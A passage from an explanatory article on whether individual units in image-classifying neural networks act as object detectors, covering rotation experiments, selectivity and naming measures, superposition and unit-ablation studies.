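Neither mixture detects only beds or only lamps. No information is lost, though, because subtracting the second mixture from the first and dividing by √2 gives back the bed unit exactly. A random rotation of 256 units makes each new unit a weighted sum of all the old ones, with positive and negative weights that are typically about 1/16 in magnitude.

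After a full random rotation, the layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations removed fewer. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two other AlexNets, one trained on a later version of the Places scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of unique detectors dropped substantially in both, and dropped more in the scene network, which started with more.

The large drop in matched concepts shows that the concepts line up much more closely with single units than with random mixtures of units. If most directions held meaningful patterns, the mixtures would have matched roughly as many concepts as the original units, though different ones.

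Rotation need not reduce accuracy, since a later layer can undo it. The researchers also checked that a network can be trained with rotated units. They kept the convolutional layers of a scene network fixed, reset the fully connected layers and retrained them. The original network classified 50.3% of the test pictures correctly. After retraining, accuracy was 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with rotated ones. A network can therefore be just as accurate with far fewer units that people can name, so good accuracy is not evidence that a network contains object detectors.

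The same algebra applies to class activation maps, because they are weighted sums of activation maps. Rotating the activation maps and the classifier's weights in the same way leaves every value of the sum unchanged. Two networks could therefore produce identical class activation maps for every image, even if one had five times as many unique detectors as the other.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) point to ReLU, the step that replaces negative values with zero, as a reason why training would line concepts up with units even though accuracy does not depend on it. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so if one mixes the bed and lamp units before this step, a negative mixture becomes zero and no later layer can recover what was in it. Godfrey and colleagues prove that an invertible linear change made before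 ReLU can be undone afterwards only if it reorders the units, multiplies each by a positive number, or does both. Single units are therefore special directions in any network that uses ReLU.

They tested the idea by repeating the rotation on three networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the number of units that matched a concept fell, as it had in AlexNet. In a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU at the end of each block of layers, the number did not change. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that also lacks a ReLU at that point, it rose. The two networks without the ReLU had far fewer matching units before the rotation, so there were fewer matches for it to remove. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the units of a modern network are as meaningful as AlexNet's.

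The experiment compares units with random mixtures, but a carefully chosen mixture can do much better. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) trained a program to find 512 useful directions in ResNet18. Of these, 407 counted as detectors under the same 0.04 cutoff, covering 269 concepts, including 165 scenes and 66 objects. This result agrees with the guessing experiments, in which people understood recurring combinations of units better than single units.

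### What changes the count

Bau and colleagues compared many networks at the last convolutional layer, where most object detectors are. Among those trained with labels, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later placed DenseNet second. So deeper networks tended to have more unique detectors.

These designs differ in width as well as depth. ResNet's last layer has 2,048 units and AlexNet's has 256, so ResNet has more chances to match a concept. Zhou and colleagues list this among the biases of their measure. VGG had the most unique detectors as a share of all units in the layer. Zhou and colleagues also tested width directly by giving AlexNet 768 units in its last convolutional layer instead of 256 and simplifying the layers after it. The number of unique detectors rose clearly, while accuracy stayed about the same. The number rose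 little further with 1,024 or 2,048 units. The guessing experiments of Zimmermann and colleagues showed that having more detectors does not make a typical unit easier to understand.

Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet objects. This confirms the 2014 finding without relying on workers' impressions.

When the researchers retrained the scene AlexNet three times from new random weights, the counts were similar each time, but some changes to the training procedure did affect them. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which keeps rescaling each unit's outputs to a standard range, greatly lowered the count, though accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for training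 to rotate the units. But batch normalisation can't always lead to a low count, because ResNet uses it throughout and came first in the comparison.

Detectors of objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps. At 256 pictures per step, that is roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training pictures. Units in the last layer did not start as texture detectors and later become object detectors, but some changed which object they detected. Zhou and colleagues describe two units that first detected roads, after which one came to detect cars and the other airplanes. Cars stand on roads and airplanes on runways, so these units may have learned to detect the setting before the object.

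The 2014 study offered only correlational evidence that units form for objects that help with the task. Zhou and colleagues obtained better evidence by continuing to train already trained networks on a different task. When they switched a network from ImageNet objects to scenes, a unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which are common in pastures and corrals. When they switched a network from scenes to objects, several units became dog detectors, and the number of different objects detected slowly fell.

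About half of the 256 units kept their concept in each direction (139 and 135). Those that changed often switched to a concept that looked similar. Of the 117 that changed when going from objects to scenes, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with similar colours. The labels affect what units detect, but what a unit already responds to limits what it can come to detect.

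### An airplane detector in a scene network

The best-known single example comes from a VGG-16 network trained to sort pictures into 365 kinds of scene, which Bau, Zhu and colleagues examined in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). They made each unit's mask cover its top 1% of positions instead of 0.5%, which raises the largest concept that can pass from 12.5% to 25% of the pixels. They also replaced hand-drawn labels with the output of a segmentation model that marks 1,825 concepts in any picture, so they could score units on scene pictures that nobody had outlined. Because of these changes, the counts are not directly comparable with those from 2017.

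The last convolutional layer has 512 units, which matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours at the same IoU threshold of 0.04. Units two layers earlier matched only 28 object classes but slightly more parts (25). Several units often matched the same concept, so 51 is not the number of units that matched objects.

Unit 150 matched airplanes. Its IoU with the airplanes marked by the segmentation model was 9.0%, more than twice the cutoff. No training label named an airplane. Five of the scene categories relate to aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but pictures in these categories do not always show an airplane.

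It is hard to tell how good the unit is from this figure alone. Airplanes are rare, but the method counts the unit as active on 1% of all positions, however few of them contain airplanes. If airplanes covered 0.2% of the pixels, for example, even a perfect unit could not score above 20%. An IoU of 9.0% would then mean that the mask covered about half of the airplane area and nine tenths of the mask lay on something else. The segmentation model also makes mistakes, and its average IoU with human labels is 23.4% for objects.

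Bau and colleagues therefore tried the unit on ImageNet, which has different pictures and two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane". They classified a picture as an airplane if the highest value in the unit's activation map exceeded 23.4. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the share of airplane pictures it accepted and the share of other pictures it rejected. Guessing would give 50%. This is a strong result for a single unit in a network that never had "airplane" as a label, and it shows that the unit can detect airplanes in pictures outside its training set.

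Balanced accuracy gives the two airplane classes as much weight as the other 998 put together. If the rule accepted 85.6% of airplane pictures and rejected 85.6% of the others, it would accept about 1.7 airplane pictures and about 144 others in a typical thousand, so roughly one accepted picture in 85 would show an airplane. The unit is good evidence of an airplane when airplanes are as common as everything else combined, but weak evidence when they are rare. Bau and colleagues switched units off to investigate a separate question, whether the network needs the unit to recognise an airfield.

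### Networks trained without labels

All the detectors so far come from networks that had labels of some kind. Self-supervised training instead sets a task whose answer is already in the training data. A network might add colour to a grey picture, put shuffled tiles back in order or predict the sound that goes with a frame of video. Zhou and colleagues examined twelve such networks, nearly all with the AlexNet design, and found many texture detectors but few object detectors. The units reflected the task. The network that coloured grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, since its input had no colour, while the one trained on sound had some units for objects. Many object detectors appeared in a ResNet18 trained from scratch to help write captions, which name the objects in a picture.

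Newer training methods can produce object detectors without labels, although in 2017 detectors had seemed to depend on people supplying labels or words. In contrastive learning, a network learns to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. In *UniMoCo*, Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021) applied Network Dissection to ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet pictures. The contrastive network trained without labels had more detector units than the one trained on labels in the usual way. Adding labels to the contrastive method raised the number of detectors further. The number of different concepts showed no clear trend, and was highest when 10% of the pictures had labels. Even without labels, training on ImageNet benefits from human choices, because people collected its pictures to show one main object each.

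Bau and colleagues examined an image generator that had learned, without labels, to produce pictures of kitchens. Units in its middle layers matched ovens, chairs and other objects in those pictures. These units are active before the picture exists, so they are not detectors in the usual sense.

The newest measurements are of transformers, which cut a picture into patches and compute a list of numbers for each. Researchers treat each position in the list, called a dimension, much like a unit. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compared DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, with one of the same design trained on the ImageNet categories. It measured how well a single dimension could separate each of twelve broad groups of pictures, such as birds or furniture, from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best dimension scored above 0.70 for nine of the groups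 in DINOv2 and for eleven in the transformer trained with labels. Labels made a bigger difference to how many dimensions scored above 0.70, with 30 for primates and none for dogs in DINOv2, compared with 107 and 8 in the other transformer. These scores are modest, and they are for whole pictures, so they do not show that any dimension marks where an object is.

The features a transformer learns depend heavily on which label-free task it is trained on. *Masked autoencoders* (MAE) learn to fill in missing patches. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) found simple textures even in the last layer of such a network, whereas DINOv2 already responded to more complex things in its middle layers. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) found a similar difference when it tested whether a simple program could tell from the lists of numbers for two patches if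 they belong to the same object. The program was right in up to 90.2% of cases for DINOv2, 84.2% for a transformer trained with labels and 76.3% for MAE, which was only 3.7 points above the baseline. The program used all the dimensions at once, so its high accuracy for DINOv2 does not show that any single dimension separates objects.

The old finding that self-supervised networks have mostly texture units thus applies to the training tasks used at the time, and perhaps to tasks such as filling in patches, where texture helps a lot. It does not hold for training without labels in general.

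### Names from outside a fixed list

Broden required a great deal of human labelling, and its list of words is fixed. Later methods name units without needing outlined objects. MILAN, the method in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes a phrase for each unit. For about 20,000 units from seven networks, people described what the active regions had in common, and a program learned to write such descriptions. To avoid phrases that would suit almost any unit, MILAN selects descriptions that are likely for this unit but unlikely overall. One unit responded to grass, but only near animals, a pattern for which Broden has no word. In all four networks compared, MILAN's phrases were closer to human descriptions than Network Dissection's names were. MILAN still makes mistakes, such as describing a unit for dog faces and cupcakes without mentioning the cupcakes.

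Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, also did without human descriptions of units. Their method uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, which can score how well any word fits any picture. It gives each unit the word whose scores across thousands of pictures best follow the unit's activations. The list of candidate words can be any length, and they used 20,000 common English words. They checked the names on the final layer of a scene network, where each unit stands for a known class. With the same list of words for both methods, CLIP-Dissect found exactly the right name for 58% of the units and Network Dissection for 44%. In hidden layers, which have no known right answers, CLIP-Dissect's descriptions were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units.

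CLIP-Dissect is less useful for interpreting heatmaps because it averages each activation map into one number before comparing anything. Its names describe the kind of picture that activates a unit, but not where in the picture the unit responds. A unit that fires on the pillow and one that fires on the curtains could both get the name "bedroom". Network Dissection does test location, despite the oddities of its threshold.

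More recent methods search for names more actively. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model suggests a concept, an image generator draws it, and the image is run through the network under study to measure how strongly the unit responds. The language model then uses the result to suggest another concept. For one unit, the first suggestion was "pool table", but weightlifting produced a stronger response. On average, about a quarter of the concepts found this way were missing from standard lists. Because the search favours concepts that activate the unit most, its names again describe the top of the unit's activation range.

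The images that activate a unit most strongly also mislead when two things often appear together. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) describes a unit that responds to cartons. Cats like to sit in cartons, so a program given only these images may label it a cat unit. The paper's method adds similar images that activate the unit weakly, such as cats without cartons, and names what differs. Oikarinen describes two methods that don't give a unit a single name. One divides the unit's activation range into five bands and explains each separately, and the other writes the unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat.

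## How selective the units are

A unit can make two errors: failing to respond when an object is present, and responding when it is absent. The tests on object parts showed that the strongest responses alone do not show how common either error is. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) measured both in AlexNet in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* and concluded that its hidden layers contain no object detectors.

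### Counting both kinds of error

The researchers ran about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures through an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded how strongly these pictures activated 233 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer and 4,977 units in the two fully connected layers after it.

To use a unit as a detector for a class, one chooses a threshold and counts every picture that activates the unit more strongly as a detection. Three numbers describe the result:

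hit rate = pictures of the class above the threshold ÷ all pictures of the class

false-positive rate = other pictures above the threshold ÷ all other pictures

informedness = hit rate − false-positive rate

Informedness is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that passes the threshold equally often whether or not the class is present. Gale and colleagues tried every class and every threshold for each unit and kept the best result.

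They compared this with two measures that earlier studies had used. One was precision, which they approximated by taking the 60 pictures that activated a unit most and finding the most common class label among them. The other, class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), compares a unit's mean activation for a class with its mean for everything else:

CCMAS = (class mean − other mean) ÷ (class mean + other mean)

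A CCMAS of 0.9 means that a unit's mean activation for the class is 19 times its mean for all other classes. In the second fully connected layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while the most common class among its strongest responses was the orangutan. The averages are misleading because many pictures do not activate a unit at all. A unit that responded to only one picture would have a perfect CCMAS of 1.

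Gale and colleagues also searched AlexNet for units that respond more strongly to every picture of one class than to any other picture, and found none. Some of the same researchers had found units this selective in small recurrent networks trained to remember several words at once, where a unit might respond to every word containing the letter *j* and to no other word.

### The Monarch butterfly unit

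The main example is a unit in the first fully connected layer. Monarch butterflies appeared in 59 of the 60 pictures that activated it most, a precision of 0.98. Its CCMAS was 0.92 and its maximum informedness was 0.82. It would count as a Monarch butterfly detector by the 2014 standard, which required a precision above 0.75.

Gale and colleagues rejected that name because butterflies appeared over the unit's whole range of activation. Of the collection's 1,241 Monarch pictures, only 59 were among the 60 pictures that activated the unit most, and 72 did not activate it at all. By the researchers' count, more than 99% of the pictures above the lower threshold that gives the best informedness were not Monarchs.

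The figure of 59 out of 1,241 is weak evidence against the unit. If only 60 pictures pass the threshold, at most 60 Monarchs can be found, so even a perfect detector would have a hit rate of only 4.8%. A fairer test is to lower the threshold until the first picture of something else passes. The best unit in the study, in the second fully connected layer, had found 8% of the Monarchs by that point. That is a poor result, though a single mislabelled or odd picture among 720,000 could cause it. The pattern across the units was similar when 5% of the detections were allowed to be wrong.

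The 99% figure is the share of detections that are wrong, which, as with the airplane unit, depends heavily on how rare the class is. Gale and colleagues call it a false-alarm rate, which their methods section defines as the share of pictures outside the class that pass the threshold. But if 99% of those pictures passed, informedness could not exceed 0.01.

A hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 8%, for example, would give the unit's informedness of 0.82. The threshold would then admit about 1,117 of the 1,241 Monarchs. It would also admit 8% of the 720,295 other pictures, or about 57,600. Of some 58,700 detections, 1.9% would be Monarchs and 98.1% would be something else, even though the unit had rejected 92% of the other pictures. (The published figure of more than 99% is slightly too high. Since 72 Monarchs never activated the unit, an informedness of 0.82 allows at most about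 98.7%.)

The same hit rate and false-positive rate look very different in other collections:

| Share of all pictures that show the class | Share of detections that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 92% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.17% (Monarchs in this study) | 1.9% |

In this collection, a unit that found 90% of the Monarchs would have to reject about 99.84% of everything else for half of its detections to be right. Almost no unit would meet that threshold for one class in a thousand. The unit in the example still carries information, since Monarchs are eleven times as common among its detections as in the whole collection.

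Gale and colleagues suggest that a unit can reasonably be called a "detector" if some activation threshold admits more than half of the pictures of a class, and more pictures of that class than of everything else. By that standard, the same unit, with these error rates, would fail on ImageNet but pass in a collection where one picture in ten showed a Monarch.

The airplane unit found by Network Dissection shows how much the disagreement depends on the word "detector". Informedness is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the airplane unit's balanced accuracy of 85.6% gives an informedness of 0.71. The butterfly unit separates its class better, with an informedness of 0.82. Yet Network Dissection presented the airplane unit as a successful detector, while Gale and colleagues presented the butterfly unit as a failed one. Gale and colleagues accept that the choice of standard is partly a matter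 of terminology. Apart from terminology, they claim that the butterfly unit responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarch pictures than in others. This is consistent with the unit's score, and it could equally be true of the airplane unit.

The butterfly unit also has limited relevance to heatmaps because it belongs to a fully connected layer, so it has no activation map and cannot mark where a butterfly is. In the last convolutional layer, the highest precision over the top 100 pictures was only 0.77. However, ImageNet's labels make this test hard for a unit that responds to a broad category. They divide dogs into more than a hundred breeds, so a unit that responded equally to all dogs, and to nothing else, would have very low precision for any one breed.

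Rarity matters less when the heatmap is for a picture that the network has classified correctly. Beds are rare among all photographs but appear in most bedrooms, so in a bedroom picture the activation of even a moderately selective bed unit is good evidence of a bed. If the network has mistaken a hospital corridor for a bedroom, beds may be much less common in pictures of that kind, so the same activation would be weaker evidence. People often want an explanation because they suspect such a mistake.

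### Bus units and synthetic images

Gale and colleagues next tested units in the convolutional layers of GoogLeNet and VGG-16 that Network Dissection had named bus detectors. They used 100,000 pictures, 100 from each ImageNet class, and combined the school bus, trolleybus and minibus classes to get 300 pictures of buses.

On average, all the units responded more strongly to buses than to other pictures. The best unit in a VGG-16 trained on scenes had a mean activation of 158 for buses and 15 for everything else. Buses accounted for 53 of its 100 strongest responses, about 177 times the chance level, since they made up only 0.3% of the collection. This is considerable selectivity for a network that had no training label for buses, but 0.53 is below the 0.75 that the 2014 study required.

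Other units did much worse. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, 25 units had passed the 0.04 IoU threshold for buses. About a third of them, including the one with the highest IoU, had no picture labeled as a bus among the 100 that activated them most strongly. The rarity of buses does not explain their absence from a unit's strongest responses. Some of these pictures may have buses in the background, since each ImageNet picture has only one label, but more likely Network Dissection gave some units the wrong name, or one that is accurate only for the pictures in Broden.

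The researchers also showed five or six participants a panel of 100 synthetic images for each unit and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. A shared colour, shape or texture did not count.

For the last convolutional layer, participants said there was a common object 21.7% of the time. At least 80% of them agreed that there was one for only 11 of the 256 units (4.3%). When participants agreed on an object, it matched the class of the unit's most active photograph only about a third of the time. For one unit, participants saw dogs, and the most active photograph showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

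The results for the output layer suggest that this test misses many selective units. Each output unit stands for one class by design, yet only 59.3% reached the 80% level. When people agreed about an output unit, their answer matched its class 95.4% of the time. The 4.3% figure for hidden units is therefore probably too low. It is also not comparable with the 55% of object units in the 2014 scene network, because workers judged those units from photographs.

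### Scores that can tell a good label from a bad one

Different measures of the same unit can thus support opposite conclusions. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) asked which measures can distinguish the right label for a unit from one that is too broad or too narrow.

Suppose a unit responds only to pets, and six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit responds to the first three, which are all animals as well as pets, so the share of its strongest responses that fit the label is 100% for both "pet" and "animal". The hit rate, which is the share of pictures fitting the label that the unit responds to, doesn't penalize labels that are too narrow. "Dog" gets a perfect score because the unit responds to every dog, even though the label omits cats. IoU gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33, so only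 the correct label gets a perfect score.

The researchers turned this into two tests. In one, they randomly deleted half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. In the other, they randomly added false labels until the concept had twice as many labels, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should give the altered labels a lower score. They applied both tests to 18 measures, using units from vision and language models and simulated units that matched their concepts perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the units in every version of the tests.

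Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision–recall curve. The F1 score combines the hit rate with the share of detections that are right, and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. The precision measure from the 2014 study failed completely, since adding false labels never lowered its score. (Oikarinen and colleagues call that measure "recall" because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

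Balanced accuracy also failed, again because of rarity, whether the unit was treated as a detector of the concept or the concept as a predictor of the unit. Suppose a unit responds to all 200 cats in a collection of 100,000 pictures and to nothing else, but someone labels it "black cat", which covers 100 of them. Its hit rate for black cats is still 100%, and its false positives are the other 100 cats among 99,900 pictures, a rate of 0.1%. Informedness falls only from 1 to 0.999, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. The 0.71 for the airplane unit and the 0.82 for the butterfly unit therefore show that the units separate their classes from most other pictures, but not that "airplane" and "Monarch butterfly" are the best names for them.

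The butterfly unit scores worse on IoU computed over whole pictures. In the worked example, its IoU would be 1,117 ÷ 58,865, or 1.9%. At the threshold that admits 60 pictures, it is 59 ÷ 1,242, or 4.8%. A threshold between these two might give a higher IoU, but both figures support Gale and colleagues' doubts about the unit's name.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units whose correct labels they knew, most of them in output layers. They calculated how reliably each measure ranked correct labels above wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81 and the 2014 precision measure 0.67. Correlation is also more relevant to readers of heatmaps, because it uses the unit's full range of activation, as a heatmap does, while IoU divides activation into "on" and "off" at a threshold.

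### Texture, local shape and context

A unit can be highly selective for a class without responding to the whole object. It might respond to the orange-and-black pattern on a monarch butterfly's wing, or to something that often appears around the butterfly. Scores based on whole images cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The networks usually classified these pictures by texture, while people usually classified them by shape.

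In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) looked for the same preference inside the network. They repainted photographs to make pairs that showed either the same objects in different textures or different objects in the same texture. If a unit's values correlate across pairs that share only an object's outline, the unit carries information about shape. From these correlations, they estimated that 349 of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last stage encode shape and 692 encode texture, and assigned the rest to neither. When the network was trained on repainted pictures, which makes texture useless for the task, the estimates changed to 536 for shape and 477 for texture.

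These are estimates for the whole layer, made by dividing its units in proportion to total correlations, so they don't identify which 349 units encode shape. The method also seems to have a high baseline. It assigned 276 units to shape in a network designed to use only patches nine pixels wide, which cannot detect the outline of a large object, and only 73 more in ResNet-50. The comparison between networks is more informative than the counts themselves.

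In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) seriously challenge the claim about texture. They point out that the 2018 pictures had the misleading texture in the background as well as on the object, which gave texture an advantage. They instead took 800 pictures from 16 broad categories, removed one kind of information at a time, and measured how much of its accuracy a network kept.

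A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80% of its accuracy when the researchers smoothed away fine texture. It kept 83% when they cut the pictures into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys an object's overall outline. With a 6-by-6 grid, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The researchers conclude that such networks depend mostly on local shape, such as the form of a part. A more modern training procedure raised the 28% to 62%, so the weakness is not built into the network's design.

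These results for whole networks fit what researchers have measured in single units. The pieces in the 3-by-3 grid are about 75 pixels wide, close to the average measured receptive field of 72 pixels in AlexNet's last layer. Those in the 6-by-6 grid are half as wide. If ResNet-50's units respond to patterns on a similar scale, the 3-by-3 grid would leave most of these patterns intact, while the 6-by-6 grid would cut through them. A unit named "bed" may then be responding to the corner of a mattress or the edge of a pillow, wherever it appears in the picture.

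The balance between shape and texture may also change with the strength of the response. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) compares texture images generated from a network's responses to a picture, with and without the strongest responses. The images generated without them lost much of the picture's structure and kept mostly texture. The evidence is a visual comparison of examples, but it agrees with the result for the horse unit in Network Dissection, whose best match became "brown" when the mask included weaker activations. A heatmap may therefore include a good deal of texture even when the units respond most strongly to objects.

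There is less evidence about context. Islam and colleagues mention a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its makers had deliberately chosen training pictures in which wolves appeared with snow and huskies did not, so it shows that a network's features can support such a shortcut, but not that ordinary training produces one. The clearest examples among single units are the two that detected roads before they detected cars and airplanes, and the one that responded to grass only near animals. Hit rates based on image-level labels cannot expose a unit that responds to snow instead of wolves, but pixel-level scoring can, because the active region would fall outside the animal.

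### Several concepts in one unit

A much-cited polysemantic unit in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). One explanation for such units is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units.

Two units can carry three concepts in this way. Suppose the first unit outputs 1 for a bed or a cat, and the second outputs 1 for a car or a cat. A later layer can recover all three concepts, with negative results replaced by zero:

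bed = first − second

car = second − first

cat = first + second − 1

Suppose one unit responds to beds and cats, and another responds to cars and cats. A bed alone gives outputs of 1 and 0, which a later layer correctly classifies as a bed. A cat gives 1 and 1, which the layer classifies as a cat. A bed and a car together also give 1 and 1, so the layer misclassifies them as a cat. If beds and cars seldom appear in the same picture, this error does little harm, and the network can represent an extra concept. Sharing units in this way therefore works best for concepts that are rare and seldom occur together.

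The network in this example can detect beds, although neither unit is a bed detector. Both units would score poorly on a selectivity test, and a picture of the first unit's strongest responses might show beds, cats or a mixture. A heatmap could still locate the bed correctly, because with a weight of 1 for the first map and −1 for the second, the two responses to a cat would cancel and the response to the bed would remain.

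### Units that different networks share

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found that units become more selective in larger networks, but only in part of the network. If training forces some concepts to share units, the extra room in a larger network might be expected to make units more selective throughout. The researchers studied "Rosetta neurons", units that respond in nearly the same way in networks trained separately. The vision models they compared are all transformers, with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for convolutional networks.

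To find these units, the researchers ran 50,000 generated images through two models and correlated the activations of every unit in one with those of every unit in the other, position by position. Two units counted as a match if each was the other's most correlated unit. Untrained networks gave few matches, and the number did not rise systematically with network size.

In trained models, the number of shared units grew as the total number of units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many units would have three to five times as many shared units, so the fraction of units that are shared would be a third to a half as large.

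The shared units also became more selective. The researchers showed the 20 strongest responses of sampled units to GPT-5.4, a language model that can interpret pictures, and asked whether they reflected a single visual feature. In larger models, it answered yes more often for shared units and less often for the rest. This agrees with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that units in more accurate networks are harder to understand on average, since the less selective units make up a growing majority. But the test has the usual weakness of relying on the strongest responses, and it substitutes a model's judgement for human understanding.

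Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern as the best use of limited capacity. They rank the features of the training data by importance, so that feature *r* has importance *w*ᵣ proportional to *r*^(−β), with β greater than 1. For each feature, *s*ᵣ measures how cleanly a single unit isolates it. A network with *N* units then does best to

maximise Σ *w*ᵣ log(1 + *s*ᵣ), subject to Σ *s*ᵣ ≤ κ*N*,

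where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a mixed feature cleaner helps a lot, while purifying one that is already clean helps little. The solution is to isolate features up to a certain rank *r*₀ and leave all the others mixed:

*s*ᵣ = (*r*₀ ÷ *r*)^β − 1 for *r* below *r*₀, and 0 beyond it

Using the whole budget makes *r*₀ grow in proportion to *N*^(1/β). Because β is greater than 1, the number of isolated features grows more slowly than the number of units. A larger *r*₀ also raises *s*ᵣ for every feature that was already isolated, which explains why the shared units become more selective. The observed powers of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. The model assumes that superposition exists and that importance falls off in this way, so its good fit is not independent evidence for either.

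Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied 162 vision models, 99 of them convolutional, but did not examine single units. They used 50 dimensions to summarise which pictures each model treats as similar, with each dimension grouping some of the pictures together. People found no clear theme in 78% of the dimensions that were most specific to one model, but in only 4% of those that recurred most widely. Rotating the axes of a network's activation space would leave these dimensions unchanged, so the networks may share many concepts that people can name without having a single unit for each.

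In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that improvements to its architecture make 99–100% of the units in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. In a language model, Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) also studied language models. It found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, even though the same neuron may respond to several unrelated inputs.

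## What happens when units are removed, and how they are built

A unit can respond only to beds and still have no effect on the network's predictions, because later layers may not use it or may get the same information from other units. A unit's name and selectivity score therefore cannot show that it affects the predictions.

Ablation, which the study of object parts also used, sets units to zero to test directly whether they affect the network's output. If a network no longer recognises some bedrooms once its bed unit is removed, the later layers were using that unit. From 2018 onwards, several groups disagreed about whether the units that look most meaningful are also the ones that matter to the network's performance.

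### Selective units and overall accuracy

The dispute grew out of a study of memorisation. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. When the researchers removed units in random order, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. They also trained 200 networks on the same correctly labelled pictures, and the five that did best on new pictures lost less accuracy when units were removed than the five that did worst. Networks that generalise well seem to depend less on any single unit, which made the researchers wonder how much highly selective units contribute.

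They tested this on three networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Their selectivity index uses the same formula as CCMAS, computed for the class with the highest mean activation in that unit. They removed one unit at a time and measured how much the network's error on test pictures rose.

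In the digit network, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removing it, with a correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them might give a misleading picture of how networks work.

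They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. This is a serious limitation for object detectors. If lamps appeared equally often in 100 of 365 kinds of scene and never in the others, a unit that detected lamps perfectly would have a selectivity index of only 0.57, because its activity would be spread across those 100 kinds.

### Damage to particular classes

A unit that detects beds should matter for recognizing bedrooms and little else, so averaging accuracy over all classes can hide the effect of removing it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured accuracy for each class separately. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on either ImageNet or images of 365 kinds of scene.

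Removing one bed unit from the scene-trained AlexNet lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Overall accuracy barely reflects these losses because it is an average over 365 classes, so a 23-point drop in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points.

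Selective units are also bound to look unimportant when accuracy is averaged over all pictures. A good bed unit already outputs zero for most pictures without beds, so setting it to zero cannot change the network's answers to those pictures. An unselective unit is active in many more pictures, and removing it can make the network slightly worse on all of them. We would therefore expect the 2018 finding about overall accuracy even if the network relied heavily on its bed detectors to recognise bedrooms.

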